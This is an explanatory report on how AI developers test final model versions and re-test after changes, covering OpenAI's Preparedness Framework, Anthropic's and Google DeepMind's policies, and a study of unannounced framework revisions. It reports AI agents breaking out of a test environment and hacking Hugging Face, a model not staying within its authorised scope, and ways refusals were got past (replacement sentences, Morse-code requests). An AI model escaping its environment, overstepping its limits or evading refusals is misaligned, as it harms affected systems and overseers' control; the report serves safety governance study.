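# Rules on Testing the Final Version of an AI Model and Re-testing It After Changes

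## Why the tested model and the released model differ

Developers of large AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Some developers also let outsiders run tests. The public often receives a somewhat different model from the one tested, because developers keep changing a model up to and after its release. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and the checkpoint that testers receive may not be the one that the public gets. The difference between the safety-tested version and the released version is called the checkpoint gap.

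Both companies and governments make rules about this gap. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do in response to the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A few governments have begun to turn parts of this practice into law. Any such rule has to settle which version counts as "the model", which is difficult because of the way developers build these systems.

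### From training run to product

Development begins with pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

The next stage is post-training, the training done after the first large run on general data. It shapes the model's behaviour and can add capabilities. The developer may train the model on worked examples of good answers, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Developers typically alternate between this training and their own tests until the results satisfy them, so post-training produces a series of versions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation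 when the model is used, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger first runs.

At some point in this process, the developer adds mitigations, or safeguards, to limit harmful use or behaviour. Some are built into the model, such as trained refusals, while others operate outside it, such as input and output filters or account monitoring. The model is called "pre-mitigation" without these safeguards and "post-mitigation" with them.

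Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A product usually also has a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and may have tools for searching the web or running code.

Outside testers usually come in between the start of post-training and the launch. Much of their work is red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the stages at which a developer can give them access. Testing a model without mitigations gives an early view of emerging abilities, but the model is hard to use and generally does not show everything it could do. When some mitigations are in place, testers can probe the model's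 refusals and the abilities added by post-training, though its safety still differs from that of the product. Even a pre-release version with safeguards in both the model and the system may lack the policy enforcement and misuse detection of the live service. Testers can examine the full set of safeguards only in the live service, when users already have access.

Developers who want test results to better reflect the released model can give testers a near-final checkpoint, a version made shortly before release that may still receive further training. This leaves outside testers with a short access window, the time they have with a model before its release. Starting earlier gives them more time, but the model will change more before it is released.

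### GPT-4, 2022–2023

The best-documented early case is GPT-4. It finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent months testing and changing it, according to the company's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its safety tests and their results. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

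The card focuses on two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the released version, had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. More than 50 outside experts tested early versions and precursors of GPT-4-launch. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March, four days before the release.

One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. It then examined whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The versions of GPT-4 that ARC had were ineffective at these tasks.

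But ARC tested only early versions of the model, could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task), and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that the released version could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better, and that both changes were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It added that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" on these abilities in GPT-4-launch. Yet in the same system card, published on the day of the launch, OpenAI concluded from ARC's tests of the earlier versions that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

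ARC's evaluation team, which later became the separate organisation METR, eventually compared the early version with the release version. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports how both did on 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The release version completed a few more tasks than the early one. The paper suggests this may be an example of training that was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful but increased a dangerous ability.

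This evidence is thin. Each agent tried each task only once, and the release version could also handle far more text (about 32,000 tokens, or word-pieces, against about 6,000 words), so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the training. The gap also didn't overturn ARC's first finding, since Kinniment and colleagues judged that the release version, too, was far from able to replicate. OpenAI's bet turned out to be right, but it was still a bet, because the test that could have settled the matter came after the launch.

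In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later described its work on GPT-4 as an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement. It said that it lacked the access a proper evaluation needs and that there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release the model.

### Four causes of a mismatch

Here, a test result is too low if the released model is more capable or more harmful than the test suggested, and too high if the model is less so. The distinction matters because a result that is too high may delay a harmless product, while one that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

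Further training can make the results of an earlier test too low or too high. METR (2024) put three versions of GPT-4 into the same simple agent program and gave them 195 tasks in areas such as programming, computer administration and question answering. The raw pre-trained version succeeded 5% of the time and the June 2023 update 30%, so a tester who had seen only the raw version would have badly underrated the later one. Part of that difference, though, comes from elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools or extra training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version and thought better results likely. OpenAI reported that its training against false statements raised GPT-4's accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version, on tests such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions.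 A test of the earlier version would have overstated how often the later one makes such errors.

If the developer adds safeguards after the test, the result will overstate how much harmful output an ordinary user will encounter. GPT-4-early was more likely than GPT-4-launch to help plan attacks or find sellers of illegal goods. It is hard to tell how much more likely, because OpenAI's headline figure, an 82% fall in responses to requests for disallowed content, is a comparison with the older GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4-early.

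The same safeguards cause the opposite error if they are already in place when testers measure ability, because a model that refuses a task looks like one that cannot do it. Kinniment and colleagues encountered this in the phishing task, where the GPT-4 agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. The human overseers replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue, which was usually enough. A determined user might also get past the refusals, and OpenAI conceded that its safeguards remained "brittle in some cases". A result from the post-mitigation model can therefore be about right for casual users but underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

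Tools and settings can raise or lower a model's test results without any change to the model. One of OpenAI's red teamers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search and a check of suppliers' catalogues, and it found purchasable chemicals that could serve as alternatives to a given drug, which a test of the model without those tools would have missed. A poor set-up can lower scores. METR found that two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than its own very simple one when running the same model. Better tools and prompts, together with a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions, raised the success rate in METR's tests from 30% to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant on that set of tasks.

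Test results come out too high when testers face fewer restrictions than the public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested each other's public models through the interfaces that software developers use, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models for the tests. OpenAI called this common practice in tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can include extra instructions and filters.

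A model can also change after release. Its developer may fine-tune it again, connect it to new data or give it new tools. Earlier test results then understate the model's risk if the change adds ability or weakens a safeguard, and overstate it if the change fixes a fault. For example, OpenAI later connected GPT-4 to its image generator, DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a software engineer, then found that GPT-4 would in some circumstances pass on image requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English. Tests of GPT-4 before March 2023 could not have covered this combination because the product did not yet include DALL-E 3.

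### Effective compute

A rule that demands new tests after a large enough change needs some way to measure change. The usual yardstick is effective compute, training computation adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = physical training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a training run of the same size counts as twice the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

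Physical compute is fairly easy to count, but the efficiency term is an estimate, and the estimates disagree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 2.1 times a year over the same period, and attributes 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. If that is right, no single efficiency figure will work in the formula, because the same innovation improves efficiency more in a large run than in a small one.

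The choice of growth rate affects when re-testing is due. Suppose a rule requires new tests once effective compute has risen fourfold, and the developer's physical compute stays flat. The developer would have to re-test after 16 months if effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year, and after about 22 months if it grows 2.1-fold.

Post-training enhancements are a further difficulty. Davidson (2023) uses this term for techniques such as teaching a model to browse the web, asking it to think step by step, or building an agent around it. Epoch AI's summary of that research, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), reports that some of these techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. A developer who counts only training compute would barely notice such a change unless someone first estimated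 the gain and converted it into compute.

### Three answers

From 2023 to 2025, developers and governments responded to the gap between tested and released models in three ways. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI adopted paired tests of a model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set conditions that trigger re-testing, such as a rise in effective compute or a lapse of time. Governments, starting with those of Britain and the United States, set up their own testing bodies and sought access to models before release.

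## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: testing with and without safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* is dated 18 December 2023, nine months after the launch of GPT-4. In it, the company committed to running the same tests for dangerous abilities on each model, first without its safeguards and then with them, and to testing again whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, contains neither commitment. OpenAI explained why it dropped the paired tests, but its list of changes does not mention the compute rule.

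### The beta of December 2023

The beta dealt with catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI tracked four kinds of ability: cyberattack; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included gaining resources and surviving without human help. Each had four levels, from low to critical. In cybersecurity, a model counted as "medium" if it made attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks took. It counted as "high" if, with the right tools, it could find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

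Testing began with the pre-mitigation model. To measure the "worst known case", OpenAI's testers would write prompts suited to each danger and fine-tune versions of the model for the particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. The resulting score set the level of security around the model, which makes sense because a thief who copies a model can remove its refusals and train it further.

OpenAI would then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards, again looking for the worst known case. A scorecard would show both results for each kind of ability, and the scores would limit what the company could do next.

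| Level reached in any category | If the model without safeguards reaches it | If the model with safeguards reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | No extra limit | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| High | OpenAI must tighten security, and may not deploy until safeguards bring the risk down to medium | OpenAI may develop the model further but not deploy it |
| Critical | OpenAI must bring the risk down to high, and needs dependable evidence that the model will not start critical-level tasks uninstructed | OpenAI may do only work that makes the model safer |

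A forecast was enough to trigger the limits in the middle column. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting and project that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. Training has to stop until OpenAI has safeguards that would hold the risk at "high". The assessment changes because the prompting has improved, even though nobody has altered the model.

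Under the beta, OpenAI would also test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including after any rise of more than 2x in effective compute or any major algorithmic breakthrough. The company's announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, applied the 2x rule to the training run itself. If a new model would finish training with ten times the effective compute of the last one tested, OpenAI would have to test it at about two, four and eight times that level, and again at the end.

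Between training runs, the rule would have triggered new tests less often. If physical compute stayed flat, effective compute would double in roughly eight to eleven months, depending on which of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress one uses. OpenAI did not define effective compute in the beta or say what made an algorithmic breakthrough "major", so outsiders could not have checked whether a particular change required new tests. Still, a developer can at least estimate growth in compute before running any tests, and a numerical rule leaves less room to argue that a new round isn't needed.

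OpenAI made the decisions internally. A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to the company's leadership. The leadership decided, and the board could overrule it. An early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *openai preparedness framework*, welcomed the idea of deciding in advance how test results would affect development and deployment, but its author hoped OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

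### How refusals lower a capability score

A weakness of paired tests is that refusals can lower a model's score even if it answers the remaining questions as accurately as before. Suppose a model without safeguards correctly answers 120 of the 200 questions on a biology test, a score of 60%. OpenAI then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. It now refuses 150 of the questions and gets 30 of the other 50 right, which is still 60%. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, its score on the whole test falls to 15%.

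The model has lost no ability, and is still right on 60% of the questions it answers. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past four in five refusals, the model answers another 120 questions, 72 of them correctly, and its score rises to 102 out of 200, or 51%. The post-mitigation score of 15% was accurate for someone who asks once and gives up, but far too low for this attacker. Refusals hid ability in the same way in the GPT-4 phishing test.

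In the beta, OpenAI included a sample scorecard, which it labelled as purely illustrative. The imaginary model in the sample cannot find and complete freelance jobs on its own, but it can do some of them with extra software and assistance. With safeguards, its success rate drops to zero and its autonomy rating falls from medium to low, a level that OpenAI defined as being able to take single actions on explicit instruction. A real model with that rating might be unable to do freelance work, or it might only refuse to. The distinction matters for deployment because the beta allowed OpenAI to release a model based on the lower score.

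### Version 2: a variant that rarely refuses

OpenAI published Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. The framework gives several reasons for the revision, including that reasoning methods could now unlock new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep pace.

The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no operational role. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and it now deals with persuasion outside the framework, so a large gain in persuasive ability no longer triggers re-testing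 under the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi) objects more generally that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI can name and measure in advance.

Version 2 removes refusals from the capability test. Testers try to estimate everything an attacker could get from the model OpenAI plans to deploy. They use its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests. OpenAI notes that getting refusals this low may require a separate variant of the model. In the example above, testers would record a score near 60%, however often the public version refuses.

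Version 2 weakened the commitment to fine-tuning. Under the beta, OpenAI was to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 matches the effort to the access that attackers are likely to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Testers may therefore skip fine-tuning for a model that customers reach only through OpenAI's own service, even though someone who stole the weights would not be bound by that service's terms. OpenAI does say that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

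The results of the automated tests go into a Capabilities Report. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or expert red teaming.

If the model has reached High capability, OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each one to a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether that safeguard works and how well it has to work. The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report. It might include how much effort red teamers need to break the model's refusals, how many harmful requests the monitors catch, and how many new accounts a banned user manages to open. OpenAI also considers the risk that the model causes harm without a malicious user, and lists relevant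 evidence, such as whether the model follows its instructions in realistic tests.

Models rated High need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. Models rated Critical also need them during development, and for each tracked ability OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions and can do so without the group if necessary. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

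### Was the paired method flawed?

In the ninth item of Version 2's change log (Appendix A), OpenAI writes that it is moving beyond "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" towards a closer assessment of each safeguard. OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw, but there are good reasons for the criticism.

One is the problem with refusals described above. Another is that many safeguards don't change the model's answers in a test. The beta itself cited restricting a model to trusted users as an example of an effective mitigation. Such a restriction may greatly reduce the risk, but it won't change the model's score on a biology test. Neither will monitoring that spots a dangerous user after a week and closes the account. A developer that relied on the second score would get no credit for these measures, and might be tempted to add more refusals, which do lower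 the score but are often easy to get around.

There is also a case for the beta's approach. It required OpenAI to look for the worst known case in the safeguarded model too, not simply re-run the same tests. Testers who spend weeks trying to get past the refusals and then give the model the biology test learn both how strong the refusals are and what capabilities they hide. The two scores are also easy to compare, and the beta set a fixed limit on the result. By contrast, OpenAI's own advisers and leaders have to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

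The best argument for keeping the second run is that the model tested may differ from the one released. Safety training can change a model's abilities as well as its behaviour, as may have happened with GPT-4. Under the beta, OpenAI would have tested a model close to the released one. Under Version 2, it may test a low-refusal variant and release a different model, so any ability that appears only in the released model could go unnoticed. The beta did not fully solve this problem, because it did not require the safeguarded model tested to be the exact checkpoint released.

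OpenAI was right that a capability score is poor evidence for the strength of safeguards. The second run is still useful for the more modest purpose of checking that the released model has no capabilities that the tested variant lacked. Automated tests make that check fairly easy. Version 2 of the framework does not rule out a second run, but OpenAI no longer promises one.

### Which changes call for new tests

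Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system, including important internal ones, that substantially extends what AI agents can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
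- an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

According to a footnote to the last example, models which OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. A distilled model is usually a smaller one trained on the outputs of a larger one, and a quantised model stores its weights with less precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The rule is reasonable for most small models, which tend to be weaker than the models they are made from, but it is less reassuring for fine-tuned models, because post-training has become a main source of new ability.

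OpenAI tests an incremental update if it has brought an unexpected gain in capability, but a developer would need a test to find such a gain. Ordinary product testing may give a warning, for instance when a model does much better at programming, but it might miss a gain confined to virology. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, released in the same month as Version 2 of the framework, was the kind of incremental update for which this rule has to determine whether testing is needed.

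OpenAI also says that it will test a model during development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. It will then "select an appropriate checkpoint" to test. The framework does not specify how far through training that checkpoint should come, or how much more training may follow before OpenAI has to choose another. If it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework at all, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

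These provisions replace the 2x trigger. Version 2 has no rule tied to effective compute or algorithmic breakthroughs, and the removal does not appear in any of the twelve items in the change log. The table compares how the two versions treat some typical changes.

| Change | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A training run reaches three times the effective compute of the last test | New tests | New tests if forecasts point to a severe risk during development |
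| OpenAI prepares a new frontier model for release | Same tests with and without safeguards | Capability tests on a version that rarely refuses, then a separate look at safeguards if the model reaches High |
| OpenAI fine-tunes a released model, using little compute | New tests if needed to catch a non-trivial change in capability | New tests if the gain is unexpectedly significant |
| OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a released model | No specific rule | New assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |

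Version 2 is better in the last row, because fine-tuning access can make a model more dangerous without any change to OpenAI's own copy, and a compute rule would never cover that. Dropping the 2x figure is also defensible, since training compute is a poor guide to gains from post-training. OpenAI's remark that new abilities now need less training supports this. But the company did not announce the trigger's removal, so it did not give this as a reason. It could also have kept the figure as a minimum and added the new conditions. The 2x rule was already a minimum in the beta, which had a broader duty to test as often as needed.

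### Zhu's study of unannounced changes

The missing trigger fits a wider pattern. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks (43 files), along with whatever the developers had published to explain their revisions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Whenever a change altered what a commitment required, he checked whether a reader would learn of it from the developer's explanation.

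Zhu gives two rates because many explanations are vague. For example, a developer may write in a change log that evaluation methods have changed without saying how. The strict rate counts such a change as silent, along with changes the developer did not mention at all. The lenient rate counts only the unmentioned ones. Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict count and 118 (30%) on the lenient count.

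OpenAI's revision of the beta accounts for 42 of the changes. Zhu classed 18 as announced, 14 as partly announced and 10 as silent, which gives:

strict rate = (14 + 10) / 42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

On the strict count, OpenAI's 57% is the lowest figure for any developer in the study, so it explained its changes somewhat better than the others did. Zhu counts the footnote on distilled and fine-tuned models as a silent change. He also counts the change to a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. In Version 2, outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and whether testers are available.

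The changes that Zhu quotes in his paper do not include the removal of the 2x trigger. Going by the change log alone, the removal appears to count as silent under his definitions, because no item in the log deals with when OpenAI must run its tests. He classed Anthropic's removal of a similar compute trigger as partly announced, because Anthropic had described the schedule that replaced it.

In the study, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For OpenAI, the share was 30 out of 32. These figures leave out new commitments, of which there were 173 across all the developers, including 10 at OpenAI. With these included, such changes make up a little under half of all material changes, and 71% of OpenAI's. The figures also weight every change equally, so the loss of a minor reporting duty counts as much as the loss of a limit on deployment. OpenAI's changes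 clearly lean towards weakening, but the 75% figure can easily give the impression that developers added little to their frameworks.

Zhu also found that developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the rates were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. This suggests that developers left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to mention weakenings only in general terms.

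The reliability of the numbers depends on the coding. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu reviewed 244 of them. He had the model repeat the coding three times, re-examined 249 rows where the runs disagreed with his codes, and had fresh copies of the model code those rows again without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes mattered and which direction the changes went. Agreement on whether a developer had announced a change was only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

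Most of these disagreements were over whether to code something as announced or partly announced, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. Zhu acknowledges that he was the only human coder and that he had written the rules and held the hypothesis. All the model coders came from one of the developers in the study, which is also a little awkward. But anyone can check a clause against the two texts, and the absence of the 2x trigger does not depend on the coding.

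OpenAI uploaded a new copy of Version 2 in June 2025 under the same version label. Zhu compared the files and found only punctuation changes and the deletion of a duplicated passage.

### The 2026 additions

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is lower than the thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It also restores manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

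For the first time, the document sets OpenAI a regular schedule for reviewing its safety reports, though not for testing. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer by the standards of the EU code. For models under the EU's AI Act, it will also reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate if something has seriously undermined its earlier judgement. One example it gives is further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities.

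OpenAI adds that it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. This addresses incremental updates more directly than anything in Version 2, because releasing an update can prompt a test even without evidence of a surprising gain. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run these tests, so it could skip them without breaking its word.

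In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By then a new model, Astra, which had played no part in the incident, was close to the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. The new monitoring required about 20% more computing power.

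On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, after pausing much of its model development for about two weeks. The company also trained Astra to resist harmful cyber requests more firmly and planned to monitor the model's activity.

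In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It seems not to have done so in time. The announcement about Astra links to the April 2025 version as the framework in force, and that version is also the latest in Zhu's list of public versions, which is from the same month as the announcement. OpenAI did describe safeguards for Critical abilities in a post about one model, but after it had concluded that the model needed them. This order matters because the framework is meant to settle the consequences of a test result before the result comes in.

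In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI tested the new version rather than relying on its results for the earlier Astra, and found the fault before any public release.

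The fault was in how the model behaved. A capability test, with or without safeguards, would probably have missed it, because a model that oversteps its instructions may still score very well. This supports OpenAI's argument that safeguards, including the model's adherence to instructions, need tests designed for them. It also shows the limits of a rule that requires re-testing only after gains in capability, since an update can be more dangerous than its predecessor without being more capable.

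OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post describes new procedures, including safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders. It tests both the model and the safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. A review is due when more people are about to get access to the model, whereas the 2023 rule required new tests when effective compute had doubled, even if nobody outside the research team was using the model.

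## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: re-testing by compute and calendar

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's beta framework. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Google DeepMind announced a similar plan in May 2024, with a sixfold interval. With fixed intervals, staff know when the next test is due and don't have to notice a new danger before testing for it. Both companies later dropped their fixed testing intervals. Google DeepMind removed its figures in February 2025, and Anthropic's rewritten policy of 2026 sets dates for publishing reports but has no compute trigger.

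### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

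Anthropic would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning, new tools and similar improvements. OpenAI's 2x rule, which came later that year, set a smaller compute interval between tests but no time interval.

The tests were meant to measure a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whichever version the public would get. A model counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of training, for example after pre-training but before safety training, or if further work costing less than 1% as much as the original training would make it dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could almost certainly fine-tune its refusals away for less than that.

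Refusals would matter later, when the company wanted to release an ASL-3 model. Experts would attack the model with its safeguards on, in every form available to customers, including any fine-tuning service. OpenAI adopted a similar division between testing ability and testing safeguards in 2025.

Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's performance, for example from its cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text. This way, it would not have to estimate algorithmic progress separately. But a model can become much better at writing software or using a web browser without becoming better at predicting text, so the measure can miss much of what post-training adds. Anthropic included the three-month rule to account for those gains.

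A model tested in the middle of a training run may do badly on a test that the finished model would pass, because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that would make it useful. Anthropic promised to fine-tune unfinished models for the tests, and wrote that it might do the complete fine-tuning at higher safety levels.

If a test gave a warning, training could continue only with the next level's security in place. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been set too cautiously. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If Anthropic learned that its testers had underestimated a model it had already released, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

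### The margin between warning and danger

A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer", meaning a model should set off the warning when it has a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one.

Call the dangerous level of effective compute D, so that the warning point is D/6. In the worst case, testers run a test just before the model reaches the warning point and find nothing. They test again after fourfold growth, at 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D, and get the warning while the model is still below the dangerous level. Training can continue while they work, as long as effective compute grows by less than a further factor of 1.5. If the margin were fourfold, the same as the interval between tests, the second test might come only as the model reached D.

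To put a pass mark at D/6, testers need to know where the danger begins and how test scores rise with effective compute, and nobody had those numbers. Post-training can also use up the margin without a new training run. Suppose a model is just under the warning point at one test, and better fine-tuning then improves it as much as five times the training compute would. The model is now at about five-sixths of D, and a further gain of 20% would bring it to D. The three-month test might catch this in time, but a compute trigger that ignored the fine-tuning would not.

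### What Anthropic got wrong in the first year

In October 2024 the company reviewed how well it had followed its own policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings:

- It completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which on one reading of the text it should have done.
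- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the new policy that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and that its teams had used the three extra days to improve the tests. The delay does seem to have posed little risk. The missing techniques and the missing margin matter more, because a company can run every test on time and still learn too little from them. A sixfold margin also offers little protection if the testers underestimate the model's capabilities by an unknown amount.

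Anthropic stated that it believed "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". An employee who had worked on the policy wrote in an online discussion that there had in fact been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. This is a good defence of Anthropic's 2024 decisions, but it becomes weaker as models approach the thresholds.

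### Version 2: a quick check before the full assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came into effect on 15 October 2024 and divided the testing into two stages. Anthropic would "routinely" run a preliminary check that compared new and existing models with the last model to have had a full assessment. A new full assessment was due in either of these cases:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky areas, by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring.
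- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, could also call for one. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

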